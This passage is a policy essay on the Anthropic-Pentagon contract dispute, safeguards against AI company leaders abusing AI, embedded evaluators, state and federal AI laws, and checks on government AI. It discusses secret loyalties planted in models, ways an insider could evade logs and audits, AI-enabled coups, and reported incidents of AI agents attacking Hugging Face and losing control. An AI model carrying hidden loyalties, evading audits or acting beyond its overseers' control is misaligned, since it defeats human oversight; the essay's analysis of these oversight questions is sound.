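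Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate case for the government's position. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product.

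### The case for Anthropic

A manufacturer often knows better than its customer what a product cannot do. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposed limits on Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing military judgement. An engineer can similarly refuse to certify an aircraft for a dangerous manoeuvre without taking over the air force's command decisions.

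This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic's main concern was that Claude would make mass monitoring possible. The government says it asked only for lawful uses, but Congress wrote much of surveillance law before AI began to make mass monitoring cheap, so a promise to obey that law offers little protection.

Anthropic also didn't claim a right to government business. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and her March injunction let it do so. Anthropic objected to being labelled a national security threat and to losing customers with no connection to the armed forces. If officials can do this to any company that turns down a demand, other companies will agree to terms they consider dangerous, and the public may never hear about their doubts. When Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop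 criticism of the president, its lawyer would not say yes or no.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. So the dispute did not simply divide the military from technology companies.

### Could a developer restrain the government?

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only contractual. Once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not technically enforce the limits or directly see how the military used it. Officials willing to break the contract could have ignored the limits and might never have been caught. Instead, Pentagon officials spent months trying to get the limits removed, which suggests that the written terms mattered to them.

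The restrictions did not keep Claude out of military operations. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development. That would make the dispute much wider, but RedState reported that Anthropic allowed weapons development and objected only to the two uses. Unless the terms have changed since, Michael was exaggerating.

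Anthropic's refusal could keep its own product out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still build them with another company's AI. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. Hegseth had reason to exaggerate his alternatives, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff reported by The Information, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had negotiated as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival that had just won the business.

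If several companies offer similar models, the Pentagon loses little beyond the cost and delay of switching when one refuses its terms. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, force a company to work for it, or build its own models. But a few companies acting together would then have held a veto over military policy, which is what the Pentagon says it fears.

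### Could the government restrain the developer?

The Pentagon's own purchases gave it little leverage. Its contract was worth at most $100 million a year, against Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $47 billion:

$100 million ÷ $47 billion = about 0.2%

Hegseth's boycott was much more threatening, because it reached Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 of them contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract that had no connection to warfare. Anthropic estimated in a lawsuit that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if they stayed in force. Lin's injunction came within a month, so nobody knows how large the damage would have been.

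Anthropic kept its two restrictions and continued to grow. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence work could hardly have held out so long. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and the government may gain more from that fear than from anything it takes from Anthropic.

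Competition also made the boycott harder to justify legally, because the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from other companies. Lin also saw a contradiction in Hegseth's threats, since invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats are less contradictory if Hegseth wanted to stop depending on Anthropic's consent, since he could do that by either compelling the company or replacing it.

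### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company challenged the majority's reading of FASCSA, the lack of notice, and the treatment of its evidence of retaliation, and argued that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on due process. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

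Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse expects the full court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

Meanwhile, defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they may use it elsewhere. The ban's scope is unclear. National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting tool that only indirectly supports a defence contract, and suggests that some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. If they do, the narrower ban will have some of the same effect as the boycott that Lin struck down.

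### A dispute about buying, not licensing

The Pentagon acted as a customer in this dispute. It never claimed that Claude was too dangerous for the public, and ordinary users kept their access throughout. It objected that Claude had too many restrictions, whereas a safety regulator would more often object that a model had too few. Neither court had to decide how dangerous an AI model must be before the government may block it. The closest example in 2026 of the government blocking a model because of its dangers was the June export-control order.

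The dispute therefore can't show that a licensing agency would abuse its powers. Such an agency might have independent leaders and a narrower job than a wartime defence secretary, but it would also have more power over AI companies than any single customer has. The case also doesn't prove that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance, since officials may want no restrictions on their use of AI without intending to use it that way.

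The dispute does provide evidence that a law's wording matters. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic on the same day and for the same reasons, and the company was covered by the one that applied to "any person" but not by the one that required an "adversary". The judges' attitudes also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole result. But the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, and still upheld the ban because it read FASCSA as not requiring one.

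## What can hold the leaders of an AI company in check?

The chief executive of an AI company can dismiss an engineer who objects, rewrite internal policy and demand an exception to the security rules. A safeguard against abuse by a company's leaders therefore has to restrain people who may be able to remove it. Forethought recommends a long list of such safeguards for developers in its report on AI-enabled coups, but acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, because well-established safeguards are hard to remove and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never think of trying.

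### Rules on internal use

Forethought recommends that a developer's AI systems follow the law, whoever gives the orders. It also recommends that systems that do AI research refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, since the law might not forbid these acts. Managers would normally write and enforce these rules, so a chief executive could change them. Putting the rules into law would make that more difficult, but a law would be harder to pass than a company policy.

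An AI company can drop such rules after adopting them, as Anthropic did with part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of complaints about the company, which the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms.

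One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and no regulator or court had to approve the new version. A voluntary rule can still guide leaders who want to follow it. Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The delay of at least six weeks was probably expensive, but Anthropic chose to make it and decided its length.

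### Models that refuse to help

A model could itself refuse to take part in a power grab. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic, in what it calls a constitution, tells Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic itself, seize illegitimate power. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey important laws even when the person in charge orders otherwise.

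A developer that trains a model to follow published rules can also undo that training. Technical staff routinely retrain models for research, and any such retraining could produce a version that ignores the rules. Forethought suggests that companies either avoid making unrestricted versions or let staff use them only through a service that records every request or requires several people's permission.

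Even a model that no one has tampered with may fail to detect misuse. Lobbying is legal, and someone looking for flaws in a ministry's software may intend to repair them or to break in. Forethought wants several independent groups to test models in a wide range of ambiguous situations like these and to measure how reliably the models follow their rules.

### Logs and audits

Forethought wants companies to record how people use their models and to review the records later, alongside information about each user's job. A request to attack a bank's network is normal from an engineer the bank has hired to test it, but alarming from a chief executive with no such contract. Reviewers who see many sessions might also notice a plan that no single request reveals. The company would keep the logs, but trusted outsiders would learn who was using the systems, for what, and with how much computing power.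 An insider could evade this review by running a copy of the model on machines that keep no logs, or by choosing the reviewers.

Questioning a finished model seldom exposes a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. The auditors should ideally be independent. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought proposes that an internal team do the full audit while outsiders do a more limited one. This would be weak protection against a chief executive who can replace the internal team.

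A company can also take a digital fingerprint of a model after training, which is a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters even one of them. If several people store the code in different places, they can later check whether anyone has tampered with the model. The check can't reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training, because the weights already contained it when the company took the fingerprint.

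### Security against insiders

Forethought considers senior executives the most serious security threat, because they may already have the permissions a thief would need, or be able to demand them. It proposes dividing development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and strictly limiting who can access the model weights. A designated team would then test these defences by trying to obtain an unrestricted model and plant a secret loyalty.

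The company's own security staff would run most of these measures, but a chief executive could appoint allies to every team or replace the teams with obedient AI systems. To prevent such a replacement, Forethought wants different groups of people to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. These measures take time, and a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to drop them. Forethought therefore recommends research into faster versions.

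### Sharing new capabilities

If other people have equally good AI, a chief executive's private use of it is less dangerous. Forethought would share each kind of ability differently:

- Planning and strategy: the public where possible, or otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- AI research: employees and auditors, so that they can detect sophisticated secret loyalties.
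- Hacking: first the people who secure critical systems, with several parties watching what they do with it.
- Weapons design: no wide sharing, but oversight by more than one government body.

The developer would carry this out and could cheat by handing over a weaker model or not mentioning its best one. Forethought therefore also wants companies to disclose the abilities of models they use only internally. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already share hacking abilities with defenders, but the companies choose most of the recipients. A chief executive planning an abuse would be unlikely to choose someone who might stop it.

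### Whistleblowers and boards

If the other safeguards fail, an employee may still report what is happening. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. These companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and regularly tell their directors and senior officers about them, except any officer whom a report accuses.

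Employees can only report what they know, so a leader can limit what gets reported by telling fewer people or giving sensitive work to AI. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. This would restore some of the check that human employees provide, as long as the plotter can't retrain the system first. It could also lead to false accusations, so a person would need to review each alert.

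A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which no auditor or whistleblower can do. Forethought recommends strong, independent boards with oversight powers. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but couldn't run the company without its employees. If AI could do the employees' work, a threat to leave would matter less. But a chief executive who controlled that AI might be able to defy both the board and the staff.

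### Embedded evaluators

Audits, logs and disclosures work better if someone the chief executive doesn't employ can see what happens inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too.

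The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

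#### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted.

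Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

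Apollo's access to staff is narrower. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

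These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi thinks OpenAI has not kept its promise, but still welcomes the programme as valuable work by credible groups that OpenAI admitted voluntarily.

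#### Would they catch a chief executive?

The evaluators are mainly looking for AI that escapes human control. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass, since it would be doing what the head of the developer intended. Apollo will see training data and records of changes to training, which might expose such a loyalty by accident. Anthropic's evaluators also check whether the company keeps its commitments, but this would cover secret loyalties only if the company had promised not to plant them.

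Another limit is how much material investigators can review. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and another researcher spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, incomplete or overconfident. An insider could hide something from a small team by burying it in ordinary records.

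### Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for evaluators, including expertise and independence. They shouldn't, for example, own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pays its first one, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so Accenture, which hopes to build a large business in evaluation, has a reason not to upset its first customer.

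Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, goes further, claiming that Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement built or funded the whole field of outside evaluation, so the auditors are only legally separate from the company. Much of the article relies on personal insinuation. Its serious point is that few people outside the AI companies have the skills for this work, and many who do share friends, funders and former employers with the people they would examine. Evaluators with such ties may be slow to suspect an executive they have trusted for years, even if they are quick to spot a dangerous model.

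Conflicts of interest are easier to manage when the company doesn't pick the examiner. A regulator could assign evaluators, rotate them among companies and pay them from a fee on the whole industry. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", but as private terms between the companies and their assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for software flaws, which attackers could exploit. But if the problem is an executive's conduct, the delay gives that person a warning, so such findings should go to the board or the authorities at once.

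### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed turning embedded evaluation into a legal duty, as one of five principles for a federal law. InfoCom and Hot Air summarise what each would require:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or outside groups they license, would test models. The government could block internal training and use if the risk was unacceptable.
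3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could be officials or staff of licensed private organisations.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
5. An agency would set thresholds for capability and block models that crossed them without matching safety and security measures.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. This is a change from the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to Calvin's list of complaints.

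The principles would make it much harder for a company to keep a powerful model entirely to itself. Amodei intends the waiting period to keep people involved as AI speeds up AI research. If auditors used the wait to examine the new model, it could also stop a chief executive from having each generation of models pass a secret loyalty to the next. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. According to Hot Air, the law would probably include narrow exceptions for alignment and security work, and an executive might describe other research that way, so somebody outside the company should decide what qualifies.

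None of the principles specifically addresses executives who abuse AI. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security, but not what a company's leaders do with the model. A law could close much of this gap by requiring companies to forbid secret loyalties and letting embedded evaluators check.

Representative Greg Casar would rather ban AI that is too powerful for people to control than adopt the plan, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to Amodei's September essay, arguing that the head of the company winning the race should not be the one to set the pace.

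Hot Air complains that Anthropic's draft legislation would cover smaller rivals because it applies to models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. Anthropic's June policy framework used the same figure but applied it only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That financial condition would exempt most small companies.

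### What the law already requires

#### California

SB 53 covers the internal use of AI directly. It mainly applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, which makes some voluntary rules binding.

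The company still writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, and that this one has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a company can formally comply with the law while keeping its stricter promises voluntary.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that AI commits without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who directed an AI cyberattack would be providing that oversight, so the definition might not cover the attack. Ordinary criminal law would still apply, but it could be enforced only if someone found out.

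The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic would earn that in about 11 minutes. A lawsuit may frighten executives more. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Two other California bills concern those who evaluate AI. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct to that agency. AB 1405 addressed some of the doubts about evaluators' independence, but neither bill would have directly limited what executives do with a model.

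#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but shortens the deadline for reporting serious safety incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. An outside auditor may notice a company ignoring its published rules on internal use, which a state official reading the company's own summaries could easily miss.

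In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) defend leaving the details to developers at first, because developers know most about the technology and specific rules quickly become outdated. But they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they recommend close oversight by regulators and third parties. California has followed the advice to leave details to developers more fully than the advice on oversight.

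#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that used its best model only for research in California would probably have few duties under it.

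### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 contains more layers of control than some of these laws, but nobody can enforce it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent outside auditor, and name an independent board committee to receive all the reports. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the text at length.

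The board committee is the accord's most useful check on a chief executive, since auditors would have someone else to report to. But the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will develop the standards together. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

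Amodei, whose company had abandoned a voluntary commitment in February, welcomed the accord but argued that even one company going back on such commitments could endanger the public.

| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Company rules on internal use | Voluntary, but California can penalise breaches of a published framework | The company; California's attorney general |
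| Models trained to refuse help with power grabs | Published rules at Anthropic; related limits at OpenAI | The company |
| Outside review of usage logs | Proposed; some evaluators see monitoring systems | The company, by deciding what to share |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Early research; no law specifically requires them | The company, by deciding what to share |
| Security against senior insiders | Proposed by Forethought; company measures vary | The company's security staff |
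| Sharing new capabilities | Partial, mainly for cybersecurity | The company, sometimes with the government |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California since January 2026 | Courts |
| Independent board committee | Promised by the six companies in the accord | The board |
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic and announced at OpenAI | Agreements between company and evaluator |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York State |
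| Annual audits in Illinois | Begin in 2028 | Independent auditors and the state |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Nobody |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | A federal agency, if Congress passes a law |

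## What can hold a government in check?

Amodei's five principles would give an agency the power to block dangerous models. Legislators who grant such a power also have to stop officials from abusing it. The AI a government runs for itself needs separate limits.

### Limits on a regulator

Under a narrow trigger, officials may act only when they expect a specified harm. Published reasons let outsiders compare how the regulator treats different companies. A time limit forces officials to justify a restriction again or drop it, and an appeal puts the evidence before a judge whom the president can't dismiss. Amodei has asked Congress for a process like this, and Cato complains that current US policy lacks one.

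Leicht would also split control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism" because he thinks a lockdown is coming but need not put all control in one place. For instance, an intelligence agency might gather evidence that a model helps attackers, while a civilian agency decides whether the evidence justifies a restriction. A legislative committee could see any secret evidence, and an outside laboratory could repeat any tests. An official who wanted to impose a restriction because of a grudge would then need help from people in other institutions.

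Splitting power between agencies is the weakest check, because in the United States both kinds of agency answer to the president. The Super Intelligence Force barely separates them, since the director of national intelligence chairs it and the head of the FTC is one of his deputies. A president would find it harder to direct a legislature or an outside laboratory.

### One power, drafted twice

Suppose a legislature wants to let the government block the release of dangerous models. A broad law might need only one sentence:

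> The Secretary may prohibit the release of any AI model that the Secretary considers a threat to national security or public safety.

A narrow law might read:

1. The agency may block a model only if tests show that it gives substantial help with killing more than 100 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, and that no model already on sale gives the same help.
2. A model's opinions, and its refusal to do a task, are never grounds for blocking it.
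3. The agency must publish its reasons within three days. It may withhold dangerous details from the public, but must show them to the court, the developer's security-cleared lawyers and the legislature's intelligence committees.
4. An order ends after 30 days unless a court extends it, and the agency may not issue another against the same model without new evidence.
5. The developer may appeal at once. The court must weigh the evidence for itself and rule within 10 days.

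| What an official might try | Under the broad law | Under the narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| Block a model that criticises the government's tariffs | Call the criticism a threat to public safety | Clause 2 forbids it |
| Block one company's model and approve a friend's equally capable one | Nothing requires a comparison | The case against the first model fails once the friend's is on sale |
| Reserve a new model for the intelligence agencies | Keep the order in force indefinitely | A court must agree after 30 days |
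| Hurt a company with a groundless order | Wait until the company gives in | The court ends the order within about 10 days |
| Stop a danger that nobody foresaw | Act immediately | Ask the legislature for a new law |

The last row shows a drawback of the narrow law. Another is that, under Clause 1, if a careless developer releases a dangerous model before the agency notices, the agency can't block the next one like it. A legislature could reduce both problems by granting a short-term emergency power, but officials would then be tempted to label ordinary situations emergencies.

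The narrow law also leaves some room for abuse. If suspending one model costs Anthropic about $26 million a day, as in the earlier example, a groundless 10-day order would cost it about $260 million. A company might give in to avoid that loss, even if it expected to win in court. The legislature could make the government compensate companies for orders that a court finds groundless, which would also make officials more careful.

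Fast appeals may matter more than time limits. The June 2026 export controls lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened them, but a court that had to rule within 10 days might have. Telling judges to weigh the evidence afresh matters too, because judges who ask only whether an official acted reasonably will seldom overrule one who cites national security. Courts reached conflicting rulings on Anthropic partly because they differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon's account.

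### What has a secret court achieved?

Clause 3 relies on judges to examine evidence that the public can't see. The United States has used judges in this way since 1978, when Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court decides whether the government may spy on people inside the country who are suspected of working for foreign powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), officials must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the judges review the application without hearing from the other side.

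For decades the court seemed to approve everything, though recent figures look very different. The Department of Justice (1997) reported that the court granted all 839 applications in 1996 without changing any. The Department of Justice (2003) reported that in 2002 the court changed only two of 1,228 applications, and that the government appealed against both changes.

| Year | Applications | Granted unchanged | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
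|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 839 | 839 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2002 | 1,228 | 1,226 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The figures cover electronic surveillance and physical searches. The 2024 figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which counted 352 applications of all kinds. One of the 308 was still pending at the end of the year. In 2025, the judges changed or refused 100 of 257 applications, or 39% (Department of Justice, 2026).

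Much of the difference comes from how requests are counted. The government has to show the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it can amend or withdraw the draft if the judges object. The newer figures include those drafts, while the Justice Department's own count covers only final applications. By that count, the court approved all 250 final requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight. A perfect approval rate is poor evidence that judges approve whatever they receive, because the government may withdraw weak requests before they are counted. But a 39% rate of changes doesn't show that judges are very strict either, because, as the Administrative Office explains, a modification may be as small as a new reporting requirement or a shorter period of surveillance.

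The court seldom hears an opposing argument. It must normally appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a new or important legal question. The court and its appeals court made seven such appointments in 2024.

#### The FBI's searches for Americans

The court has had a harder job supervising Section 702, a 2008 law that let agencies collect foreigners' messages without a separate court order for each target. The targets had to be abroad, but the agencies also collected messages that Americans sent them. Each year the court approved the programme's rules, including those on when the FBI could search the collected messages for information about an American.

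In April 2022 the court found that the FBI had made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. According to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*, the judges warned that they might substantially limit the number of FBI staff with access to the data if the violations continued. The public learned of the ruling 13 months later.

The FBI changed its practices. In 2023 it began to suspend access for staff involved in a violation until someone had reviewed the case, and Congress wrote these procedures into law in 2024. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives the number of searches for Americans each year:

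- 2022: 119,383
- 2023: 57,094
- 2024: 5,518
- 2025: 7,413

The Record reports that the latest count runs from December 2024 to November 2025 and that the FBI did not explain the rise. The fact sheet gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. If that rate held for all 7,413 searches, about 80 broke the rules. According to Lawfare, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the widespread violations had ended and attributed most of the remaining ones to administrative mistakes.

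The judges sometimes refused the government outright. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, then approved a new version seven weeks later, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

These figures cover only the searches that the agencies logged. On 17 March 2026 the court reportedly ruled on the filters that analysts use to narrow search results. CyberScoop reports that the court now counts using a filter to find information on Americans as a search, with all the same restrictions. The Justice Department is appealing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a hostile commentary, says that the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency had all used filters this way without logging a search. If so, auditors could not check those searches, and the annual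 count left them out.

The ruling was still secret in October, although the two leading members of the Senate's intelligence committee had asked in April for its release within 15 days. The fall since 2022 is probably real, given the inspector general's findings, but outsiders can't tell how complete the 2025 count is.

The court's record supports having judges examine secret evidence, with some conditions. Its judges corrected a large agency when auditors gave them figures and Congress backed them with a statute. They could not correct what nobody recorded, so a law on government AI should define the uses that must be logged broadly enough to include filtering, summarising and ranking. Unlike the target of a wiretap, a developer knows that the government has blocked its model and can send lawyers to argue.

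### Limits on the state's own AI

Forethought recommends principles for how governments use advanced AI. The most basic is that government systems should not serve partisan interests or entrench the officials in power. For example, a tax office's AI could choose whom to audit based on the likely size of the error, but never on political donations. Someone needs to check that systems follow this principle, because a model can favour a party without any written instruction to do so. Forethought therefore wants both the executive and the legislature to employ people with the technical skill to examine AI systems, and members of all the major parties to receive information about what the systems can do. Opposition legislators have the strongest motive to look for partisan misuse, but they currently have few staff who could find it.

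Contracts between AI companies and governments offer another limit. Forethought proposes that these contracts give each side real bargaining power, including a veto over especially dangerous uses. It counts technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon weren't technically enforced, and the company lost the Pentagon as a customer because it insisted on them.

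For military systems, Forethought recommends several independent suppliers, so that a single hidden loyalty or security flaw can't affect every robot in an army. With four suppliers of equal size, it would affect a quarter of the robots. This works only if the suppliers are independent, since four robot makers that build on the same underlying model share its flaws. Even a quarter of an army might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

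Having several suppliers protects a country better against the head of an AI company than against its own president, who commands all the robots no matter who made them. To guard against the president, Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officers, as they do in a human army, or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a veto for judges. A president who wanted to surround the legislature would again need other people's help.

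A multi-party approval rule could guard against coups without holding up missile defence. It could let small units defend themselves immediately and require joint approval only for large deployments, or for any deployment inside the country. This would address the usual complaint that multi-party approval is slow and that a missile crew can't wait for a judge. The rule would also have to specify who appoints the approvers, because if the president could quickly replace them all, it would add only a short delay.

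Forethought also wants governments to avoid merging their country's AI developers into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks. It concedes that a merger could ease the race between companies and make theft harder. If a government does merge them, Forethought would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. It would also want several firms to sell access to the resulting models, and courts and legislative committees to have a role in oversight.

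### Existing rules for armies and police

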